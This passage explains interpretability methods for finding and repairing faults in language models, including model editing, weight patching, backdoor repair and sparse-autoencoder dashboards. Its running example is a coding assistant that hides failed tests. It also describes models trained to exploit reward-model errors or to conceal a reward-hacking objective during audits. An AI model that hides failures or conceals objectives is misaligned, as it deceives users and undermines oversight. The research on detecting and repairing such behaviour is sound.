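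Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time, and compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer on the same fact. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the right one, the percentage for paraphrased prompts, and the percentage in which the right answer was still more probable for similar subjects.

| Model and method | New answer | New answer in paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
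|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

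Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the answers for similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented much of this, but left the new fact tied to its original wording. ROME did well both at preserving the answers for similar subjects and at applying the new fact across different wordings. Fifteen volunteers rated its text as more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

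On average across many facts, the edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also strong. This seemed to confirm that a developer should edit the layers where tracing finds strong effects.

### Choosing a layer for each fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether facts with a stronger tracing effect at a given layer are easier to rewrite at that layer. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and edited them with ROME at nine different layers. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero.

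In a regression predicting how well an edit would work, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in layers 4–9 rewrote them successfully.

The relationship may be weak partly because ROME rarely failed. It achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship when they scored edits by their effect on paraphrases or similar subjects. They also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the kind closest to removing a fault. Across these methods and edits, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2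 percentage points.

Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

The two papers' results are compatible. Across many facts, tracing correctly pointed to MLP layers and the last token of the subject, and ROME works well there. But tracing a particular fact did not help in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in several others. They do not think their result invalidates tracing as a way to find where a model carries information, which they distinguish from where it is best to intervene.

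A developer repairing one fault is in a similar position to Hase and colleagues editing one fact. But they studied short English prompts about simple facts, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and a habit such as hiding failed tests could be easier or harder to localise. Some later work skips the search. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a software library's default layer instead of using tracing to choose one.

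### Where training stored the behaviour

Activation patching can find a component that merely passes on a signal. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the weights that produce the signal by comparing a base model with the same model after training to follow instructions. They give both models the same input, replace the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron in the base model with those from the trained model, and see whether the base model behaves more like the trained one.

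Their tasks come from a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or using no commas. Comparing single words would not work well here, because the model has to follow the instruction throughout its answer. So they first find a direction in the trained model's activations that represents the instruction, then measure how closely the activation at one layer points along it. The effect of replacing a component's weights is

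(patched − base) / (trained − base)

where each term is this similarity and the scale runs from 0 to 1 as in activation patching.

For the capital-letters task on Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching to neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying them from the trained model into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and copying them restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons are candidates for the source of the behaviour, while the heads collect and route the signal. Tracing backwards from the 20 most important heads led them to many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of about 0.35 on each of three models.

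Finding the source also helped in choosing which components to copy. Sun and colleagues copied the highest-ranked 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, which recovered a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions. Components selected by weight patching consistently did better than those selected by activation patching.

For the coding assistant, the two versions could be the checkpoints before and after the training that introduced the cheating. Suppose activation patching identifies an attention head that reads the test output. Weight patching might show that training barely changed that head and instead changed neurons several layers earlier. Editing the head could then block one route for the signal while the neurons still send it along others.

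The method has several limits:

- It needs two versions of the same model that differ in the behaviour. Other differences between the versions can also influence the result.
- The researchers found a reliable direction for only six of the benchmark's tasks.
- Exact tests of every neuron in a model with 13 billion parameters took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds but found only 49% of the same top thousand neurons.

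Sun and colleagues used the method to copy a desirable ability into a model that lacked it, so they didn't remove a fault either. They leave targeted repair to future work.

### Neurons to blame and neurons to change

In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair faults in code models. When a programming library changes, a model keeps writing code for the version it saw in training. For example, it may pass a parameter called `loop` to a function that no longer accepts it. The researchers wanted to correct such errors by changing a few MLP neurons.

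Each neuron adds its own vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation k. Let c be the direction that separates the right token from the wrong one and s a scaling factor from the model's last step. The neuron's direct contribution to the right token's lead is

k (c · w) / s

and changing its vector by δ changes the lead by

k (c · δ) / s

What a neuron writes now affects its current contribution but not the effect of a repair, which depends only on how active the neuron is and what the developer adds.

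Suppose s is 1. Neuron P has an activation of 0.5 and writes 8 units along c, so it contributes 4. Neuron Q has an activation of 2 and writes 0.5 units, so it contributes 1. Attribution ranks P first. But to raise the lead by 2, the developer would have to change P's vector by 4 units or Q's by only 1, so Q is the better neuron to edit.

Gu and colleagues measured this difference on three models and two sets of programming tasks, one in Python and one in Rust. For each failure, they calculated a repair that could use every neuron in a layer, then compared the neurons it relied on most with those that attribution ranked highest. The overlap averaged 0.15 to 0.20 and never exceeded 0.29 across the 1,332 cases. At those averages, two lists of 100 neurons would share 26 to 33, compared with about four for random lists. The comparison list comes from the researchers' own repair method, and other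 sets of neurons could also work.

Attribution can therefore still be useful, and their repair method, ASTRA, relies on it. ASTRA selects neurons by the size of their direct contributions, summed over the wrong tokens, then solves for changes that correct all those tokens together. With the same repair step and number of neurons, repairs using this selection method solved 11.0 and 8.1 percentage points more tasks than repairs using two gradient-based methods. Nearly all the advantage came from two of the three models. All three selection methods used some form of attribution, so this comparison does not show how much worse random neurons would be.

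How ASTRA calculates the change matters more than which neurons it changes, so a developer could choose good neurons and still get a poor repair. When Gu and colleagues corrected the wrong tokens one after another instead of together, the share of solved tasks fell by 34.2 points. The tokens depend on many of the same neurons, so each correction disturbed earlier ones.

The chosen neurons were always in the last 42% of the model's layers. ROME edits much earlier layers and also succeeds, which fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that the same correction can work in many places in a model.

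ASTRA solved 66.7% of tasks on average, up from 20.1% without repair. Fine-tuning with small added weights solved about 36%, but nearly matched ASTRA on one of the six combinations of model and programming language, at 45.2% against 47.3%. The test is fairly narrow, because ASTRA is given a rephrased version of the test task and its solution. The model must then solve the original task without a description of the change to the library. A high score shows that the correction still works when the task is reworded, but not that the model would use the new version of the library correctly in a different program.

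### Effects on everything else

ROME lowered accuracy on similar subjects by about 3 points on GPT-2 XL and 4 on GPT-J. To measure effects on problems less similar to the edited one, Gu and colleagues repaired the model on each of 132 programming problems, starting from the original model each time, and tested the result on 32 other problems. The table compares the tasks solved in their main experiment with the percentage change in BLEU on these other problems. BLEU measures how closely the model's code matches a reference solution. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME, and STAR uses attribution to select the neurons it edits.

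| Method | Library tasks solved | BLEU, MiniCPM5-1B | BLEU, OpenCoder-8B | BLEU, OxCoder-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | −10.77 | −1.42 | −4.83 |
| STAR | 48.4% | −1.66 | +0.16 | −1.59 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 35.8% | −0.15 | +0.09 | −2.37 |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | −4.11 | −0.14 | −2.03 |

ASTRA's side effects are similar to those of fine-tuning on the two larger models but much larger on the smallest, perhaps because the repair changes a larger share of that model's neurons. Finding the component first therefore doesn't ensure smaller side effects than fine-tuning. The test gives the model the correct preceding code at every step and measures how similar its output is to a reference, so it doesn't show whether programs the repaired model writes on its own would run. It also covers only one repair at a time. Gu and colleagues recommend a regression check before a developer accepts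 any repair.

Sun and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, because they didn't repair a fault. They used their component scores to merge a model trained for code with one trained to follow instructions. The merged model scored 54.0% on instruction following, compared with 40.3% when the two models' weights were simply averaged. Its score on a test of general knowledge was only slightly lower, at 54.7% compared with 55.0%. This is encouraging evidence that choosing components can preserve one ability without much damage to others, but simple averaging is a weak baseline.

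The repair with the smallest side effects is inactive most of the time. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) worked on small transformers that classify images or rows of tables. Some had a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model choose a particular answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Others gave a different answer when the researchers changed only a protected attribute, such as a person's gender.

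They first confirmed that attention to the trigger mattered. In 100 images where a backdoor attack had worked, they removed all attention to the trigger, and only three attacks still succeeded. When they removed attention to other parts of the image instead, an average of 99.3 still succeeded. This locates the fault in a part of the input rather than in a particular head or neuron.

AtPatch trains a separate detector to recognise abnormal attention. When the detector flags a token, AtPatch replaces the attention that token receives with its average on normal inputs, then rescales the rest. Suppose three tokens receive attention of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is a trigger that should receive 0.1. AtPatch lowers the first value to 0.1 and triples the other two to 0.6 and 0.3, which keeps the total at 1. If the detector flags nothing, the model runs as usual.

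Weng and colleagues reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from nearly 100% to an average of 0.46%, with an average relative loss of 0.1% in accuracy on ordinary images. With Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons and then retrains the model, the loss of accuracy was 15.2%. On one set of images, two methods that edit neurons reduced accuracy by 33% and 35%. On tabular data, AtPatch reduced the share of decisions that changed with a protected attribute to an average of 0.04%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

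These results suggest that a repair that acts only on suspicious inputs can do much less collateral damage than one that changes the weights for all inputs. But the developer then depends on a detector, which will raise some false alarms and miss some cases. Training the detector also requires examples of the fault. For backdoors, Weng and colleagues obtained these by searching for the smallest pattern that made a model choose a given class. A fault such as hiding a failed test has no trigger at one place in an image, and *AtPatch* includes no models that write text.

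### Other ways to act on a known site

A **weight edit** such as ROME or ASTRA adds no computation when the model runs, but it applies to every user. **Ablation** removes a component or a direction, which makes sense if the model uses it mainly in producing the fault. If an attention head involved in the fault also helps the assistant read error messages, removing it would harm honest work too.

**Steering** adds a fixed amount along a direction while the model runs. **Activation capping** is more selective. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. If v is that direction, with length one, and τ is a floor, capping changes an activation h to

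h + max(0, τ − v · h) v

The table shows v · h for two imagined answers, one ordinary and one in which the model has drifted out of its persona.

| | Ordinary answer | Drifted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 1 |
| Ablation of the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Steering by 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Capping with a floor of 4 | 6 | 4 |

Steering raises an ordinary answer's value well above its usual level, while capping does not change it. Ablation would be a mistake here because the developer wants the model to keep this persona.

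It is hard to choose a floor that affects only drifted answers. *The Assistant Axis* sets it near the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 samples in which a model answered questions as itself or as another character. This is roughly the average value for the assistant persona, so the cap would probably alter many ordinary answers too. Capping a single layer wasn't enough to be useful, so the researchers had to cap several at once.

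*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. A developer who tests a cap only on English conversations could therefore miss that it changes normal answers in Japanese or fails to change drifted ones.

Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a public demo that compares an ordinary Llama 70B with a capped one. They report that the capped model gives less harmful and less sycophantic answers but is "not unbreakable of course". The demo lets people try the method but does not use it as a safeguard in a commercial product.

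**Retraining on corrected data** doesn't require the developer to know which component is responsible. For the coding assistant, it could mean fixing the grader so that deleting a test never earns a reward, then repeating the affected training. This takes more compute than editing one layer, but it corrects the rewards that led the model to cheat. An edit made before further training may not last, because the model could relearn the habit from the same faulty rewards, using other components.

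### Faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

In OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use SAE features to study the mechanisms behind misaligned answers. They build on an earlier OpenAI method that compares a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selects the features whose activity differs most.

With this method, OpenAI found several features for misaligned personas that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at features that became less active and finds several related to helpful assistants. In both cases, adjusting the features changed how aligned the model's answers were.

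This is good evidence that the features play a part in the behaviour. But the researchers had caused the fault themselves, by training on bad advice, so they already knew its origin. The repair didn't need the features either, because fine-tuning such a model on a few hundred harmless examples can restore its alignment.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in the wrong language, and Anthropic did not at first know why. A tool helped trace the fault to training data. The researchers did not need to find a faulty head or layer for the tool to be useful, because developers can inspect and change training data.

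Interpretability tools do not always find the cause. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it could not trace changes from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, to particular features. Searching the text of the training data sometimes found the cause. The admission is more convincing because Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and has little reason to understate its value.

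One possible explanation for what happened with Mythos is that the cause may have been spread over too many parts of the model. Sun and colleagues found that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make a behaviour collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it. If post-training changes hundreds of features slightly, a search for a single responsible feature would fail. Either way, text search is a sensible first step for a fault with distinctive wording, because it takes little compute and leads directly to something the developer can correct.

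No known public record describes a developer using activation patching to find a fault, repairing the component it pointed to and shipping the repaired model. Developers may have done so without publishing it. The published evidence for patching-guided repair comes from laboratory studies, mostly on small open models. The published cases at developers concern features, activations and training data.

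### Testing a repair

A developer who tries a repair guided by activation patching can still test whether knowing the location helped. For the coding assistant, this test would have five steps.

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Collect prompts on which the assistant sometimes hides a failed test, run each one several times and record how often it happens. Reserve some prompts, in different programming languages and wordings, for the final test. If the assistant hides the failure in 60 of 300 reserved sessions, the rate to beat is 20%.

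2. **Localise it.** Patch between closely matched sessions in both directions, and confirm the leading candidates with exact patches. If an earlier checkpoint lacks the fault, compare its weights with those of the current model. Search the training data for similar cases at the same time.

3. **Repair it.** Apply the edit at the chosen site, then apply an equally large edit at several other sites, including some random ones. If those work just as well, the edit is effective but the location did not matter. Read the resulting sessions as well as measuring the probability of "passes", since the assistant could start to hide the failure in other words.

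4. **Test unrelated behaviour.** Check that the assistant still reports tests that really do pass, then test other code, ordinary conversation and other languages. Small tests can miss rare damage. If 300 unrelated tasks reveal no new errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence of 95%, the developer would need about 3,000 tasks without an error.

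5. **Compare with plain fine-tuning.** Give fine-tuning the same examples of the fault and similar effort in choosing its settings, then run both repaired models on the reserved prompts and the unrelated tasks. A version trained on corrected data belongs in the comparison too, if the developer found the cause there. If fine-tuning removes the fault equally well and does no more damage, the developer has no practical reason to prefer the edit, even if patching correctly identified the component.

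## What a feature dashboard shows

A feature dashboard collects evidence about what one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents. If a developer used activation patching to trace a fault in the coding assistant to a feature, they could open that feature's dashboard to find out whether it represents failed tests, test files in general or just the word "test".

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of open models, has dashboards for millions of features. The example here is feature 20156 at layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in Gemma Scope, an open collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained at Google DeepMind. One automatic method labeled the feature "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and another labeled it "dashboard".

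### One feature, panel by panel

The **top-activating examples** are the passages in which the feature reached its highest values. For this SAE, Neuronpedia searched 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If a feature reached 50 on software dashboards, but most of the tokens that activated it had values around 5 and came from text about cars, the top twenty examples would all be about software and none would show the text about cars. The examples also depend on which text is searched, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a biased dataset can make even real examples misleading.

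An **activation histogram** counts how many tokens fall into each range of activation values. In the invented example, it would have a tall group near 5 and a thin tail near 50, so a careful reader would look at passages from both. A single smooth hump can still contain two unrelated concepts, because the histogram groups tokens by activation value and not by meaning.

**Density** is the share of tokens on which the feature is above zero. For feature 20156 it is 0.003%, or about 94 tokens if Neuronpedia measured it on the same 3.1 million. The average density is about 0.09%, thirty times higher, because an average of 121 of the SAE's 131,072 features are active on each token. With so few active tokens for feature 20156, the sample could easily miss a rare second meaning. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found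 that 15% of the features in a Gemma 2 9B SAE of this size were never active in ten million tokens of web text. Only 1% were inactive on text closer to the SAE's training data, so a feature that looks dead may be active on other text.

Neuronpedia can calculate the **promoted and suppressed tokens** without running any text through the model. If d is the feature's dictionary direction and uᵥ is the vector that the model uses to score token v as the next word, the feature's direct effect on that token is

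uᵥ · d

The ten highest scores for feature 20156 all belong to forms or fragments of "dashboard", from 2.17 for "Dashboard" to 1.12 for "Dash". The lowest score in the vocabulary is −0.36, and the suppressed tokens include "wine", "Jews" and a fragment of a Polish word. An auditor has no reason to treat these tokens as meaningful, because their scores are small and some tokens have to come last in such a large vocabulary. The calculation also skips the more than 30 layers after layer 9, any of which could change the effect.

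**Similar features** are those whose dictionary directions have the highest cosine similarity to this feature's direction. They change the activation in nearly the same direction, but they may be active on different text. Features that always appear together can have perpendicular directions.

A user can type a sentence into the **box for testing new text** and see the feature's value on each token. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* calls this crucial, since top examples can mislead. The test only covers what the user thinks of typing. Also, most language models expect a special marker at the start of a text, and an SAE trained with the marker can give wrong values for the first real word if it is missing.

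The **steering control** adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. With strength c, an activation h becomes

h + c d/‖d‖

A small steering strength c may do nothing, while a large one can make the text incoherent whatever the feature represents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 8B but found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

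### Choosing between two labels

GPT-4o mini wrote the longer label for feature 20156, using a method from OpenAI that takes tokens and their activation values as input. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label "dashboard", using a method whose name suggests that its input also includes the promoted tokens. That would help explain why the label is just that word.

To choose between them, a developer needs sentences on which they disagree. The table gives the expected result under each label, not measurements.

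| Test text | "Dashboard interface or related components in code" | "Dashboard" |
|---|---|---|
| class SalesDashboard(View): | Active | Active |
| She left her sunglasses on the dashboard of the car. | Inactive | Active |
| The admin page has charts, filters and a sidebar. | Active | Inactive |
| Mr Dashwood won the 100-metre dash. | Inactive | Inactive |

The line of code can't separate the labels, though a developer would probably try that kind of text first. If the feature is active on the car but not on the admin page, "dashboard" is the better label. If it is active on Mr Dashwood, both labels are wrong and the feature may track a piece of spelling. Ronge and colleagues describe such a feature, labelled "references to coffee", which responded to the token "coff", as in "coffins".

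The word on which the feature is active also matters. If a developer enters the unfinished sentence "To see this month's sales, open the", a high value on "the" would suggest that the feature helps the model produce the word "dashboard", which neither label mentions. The developer should try several wordings of each kind of sentence and record the values, because a value of 0.5 means little if the feature usually reaches 20.

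### How models write and score the labels

People can't label millions of features by hand, so Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses Llama 3.1 70B. For each feature, the model reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the passages have in common. This costs about $200 per million features. *FADE* (2025) notes that OpenAI's original method used only the five passages that activated the feature most strongly.

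Labels based on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise and good at ruling out text where the feature was inactive, but they did not cover many passages where it was only weakly active. Labels based on passages sampled from the whole activation range covered more of these but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

A label is scored by how well a second model can predict the feature's behaviour from it. In *simulation*, this model predicts a value for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. Suppose the real values on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predicting 0, 0, 10, 0 gives a perfect 1, but 0, 0, 0, 10 gives −0.33, although it is off by only one position. *Detection* doesn't penalise such position errors, because the model only has to pick out the passages in which the feature is active somewhere. In *fuzzing*, some tokens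 in each passage are marked, and the model classifies the marks as fitting the label or not.

Paulo and colleagues compared the three methods with people's ratings of 81 labels. The costs are for Llama 70B as the scoring model.

| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

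*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts simulation at about 150 times the cost of the cheaper scoring methods, but Paulo and colleagues' own figures give 5 to 40 times when both use the same scoring model. The cheaper methods agree with human judgments about as well as simulation does, or better.

A high detection score can still be misleading. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per feature: ten random ones and four in which the feature is active. A model that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by using 100 active and 100 inactive passages, but real text isn't balanced. Suppose a label for feature 20156 matches 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, for a balanced score of 92.5%. At most about 96 of 100,000 random 32-token passages would contain an active token. The label would match about 86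 of those, along with nearly 5,000 inactive passages.

The scoring data can also reveal the correct answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut most of the active passages to put the token with the strongest activation in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. With random marks on the inactive passages, the rule's score fell to 0.880, and its advantage was no longer statistically clear.

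The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it disagreed with the right answer. Chen also didn't establish that the shortcut changes which features score best. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. A simple remedy is to repeat the test with labels from other features. On passages cut at random places, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels there.

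### When concepts and features don't match

Some features have several meanings, but even a careful label assumes there is only one. The weaker meanings tend to be hidden at low activation values. To find them, a developer can sample passages from each part of the histogram, label them separately and check whether the labels agree. If the strong examples are about software and the weak ones are about cars, "dashboard" might cover both, but no short label would accurately cover software and horse racing.

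The opposite problem is a concept **split over many features**. A larger dictionary might have separate features for car dashboards, sales dashboards and dashboards in code, so a developer who follows only one of them would underestimate how often the concept appears. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature doesn't activate on some cases because a narrower one covers them. For example, a "dashboard" feature might be inactive on "Grafana dashboard" because the SAE has a feature for Grafana, a dashboard program. The top examples can't reveal this gap because they include only text that activates the feature. To find it, a developer has to test known examples of the concept and look for other features that activate on them.

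A dashboard sometimes has **no feature** for a concept the model has learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a model that Anthropic trained to exploit errors in its reward model. An SAE trained on general text had features for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model errors that connected them. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A developer with labelled examples can check by training a probe on the raw activations.

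The dashboard doesn't show the **reconstruction error**, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. The list of active features can look convincing even when this error is large. For example, if an activation has length 10 and its error has length 5, the error has a quarter of the activation's squared length. To test whether the missing part matters, a developer can use patching to replace x with x̂ as the coding assistant writes its report. If the assistant then stops hiding the failed test, the behaviour depends on something missing from the listed features.

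### Labels that don't describe the effect

A label can accurately describe the text that activates a feature but misdescribe the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects, so discarding them would remove some useful features.

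*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the feature was strengthened to 500, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared, although the label suggests that strengthening the feature should produce more of them.

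Most of the answers at 500 were not fully coherent, so part of this change may be damage. Steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B by −200 replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text passed every coherence check. It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried 50 features on Qwen and found no other coherent switch, mainly because steering damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style.

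Suppressing any one of three features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholders. Equally strong disturbances of the activations along random directions did so in 6 of 2,400 answers. A dashboard that steers one feature at a time would miss this combined effect. Its user should also test an equally strong disturbance along a random direction before attributing a change in the output to the feature.

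*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that labels based on the tokens a feature promotes describe its effect better than labels based on the inputs that activate it, and that combining the two works best overall.

### What the tools cover in 2026

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. In October 2026 it listed about 40 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions by label or by entering text. The models are open, so users can't inspect the current Claude, Gemini or GPT models on the site.

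The available functions vary between models. Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, says every feature can be tested live, but the site has listed Gemma 3 1B without enabling search by entering text. A developer may therefore be unable to run the tests described above on a model, even if the list covers it well.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), it covers every layer and sublayer and includes *transcoders* as well as SAEs. An SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Transcoders therefore let researchers follow features through a layer's computation.

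Circuit-tracing tools build on this to draw attribution graphs, in which each node is a feature active on one prompt and each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature influences another. For the coding assistant, a graph might connect a feature for failed tests to the word "passes". Unlike a dashboard, which shows one feature across many texts, a graph shows how features interact on a single text, but readers still rely on feature labels to interpret it. Neuronpedia added circuit tracing for Gemma 3 in January 2026 and also displays graphs that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 3.5. In June, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a similar tool for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

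Commercial platforms disclose less about their coverage. Goodfire reports in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it ran its core methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open trillion-parameter model, in one night. This suggests that size alone no longer rules out this kind of analysis, but it is a vendor's account of its own engineering and does not show that the resulting labels are accurate.

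### Descriptions in sentences

An activation verbaliser takes a single activation and writes a few sentences about it. Because it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features, it can describe a concept for which an SAE has no feature.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train verbalisers as part of a *natural-language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study and turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the same model's earlier layers and turns z back into an activation, R(z). Training tries to make the difference small:

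‖h − R(z)‖²

1. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and record the activation of the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. Both models learn from these pairs, the verbaliser to write the text and the reconstructor to recover the activation. This first step explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each new activation, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor comes closest to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The share of variance explained rises to 60–80%.

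The first step is necessary because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. Some early runs without this step ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. A penalty for drifting too far also helps keep the text readable. When the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning rather than in a hidden code.

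The training doesn't reward a description for being true. A verbaliser given a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such an error can survive because a wrong but related detail still helps the reconstructor approximate the activation. Deleting related false claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, though less than deleting true claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

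Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, because themes and recurring claims were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no record of what the model was "thinking". Changing the activation gives some causal evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

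Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, have the additional weakness that the question can suggest an answer. In the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question also changed scores by up to ten percentage points.

A feature's value comes from a fixed calculation, so repeating it on the same activation gives the same number, even if the feature's label is wrong. A verbaliser may write something different each time. It also writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token session would take five million tokens. An SAE is much better suited to scanning many sessions, while a verbaliser is better suited to examining a few moments closely.

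The two methods can also be combined. Neuronpedia hosts natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic trained for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When Neuronpedia's developers gave the Gemma verbaliser SAE directions instead of activations, it sometimes produced sensible labels. The developers describe the trial as very unscientific and don't know why it works.

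## Feature dashboards in audits and training runs

A dashboard helps an auditor understand one feature, but an auditor without a specific suspicion may have millions to choose from. Judging whether features help is easiest when someone has planted a fault and knows what the auditor should find.

### Audits with a known answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

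This is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show how much any single tool contributed, and the same people cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an SAE can lack a feature for the idea that connects a model's odd habits, so features alone might not have been enough. An auditor with such an SAE could find the habits and still need the training data, or a good guess, to find what causes them.

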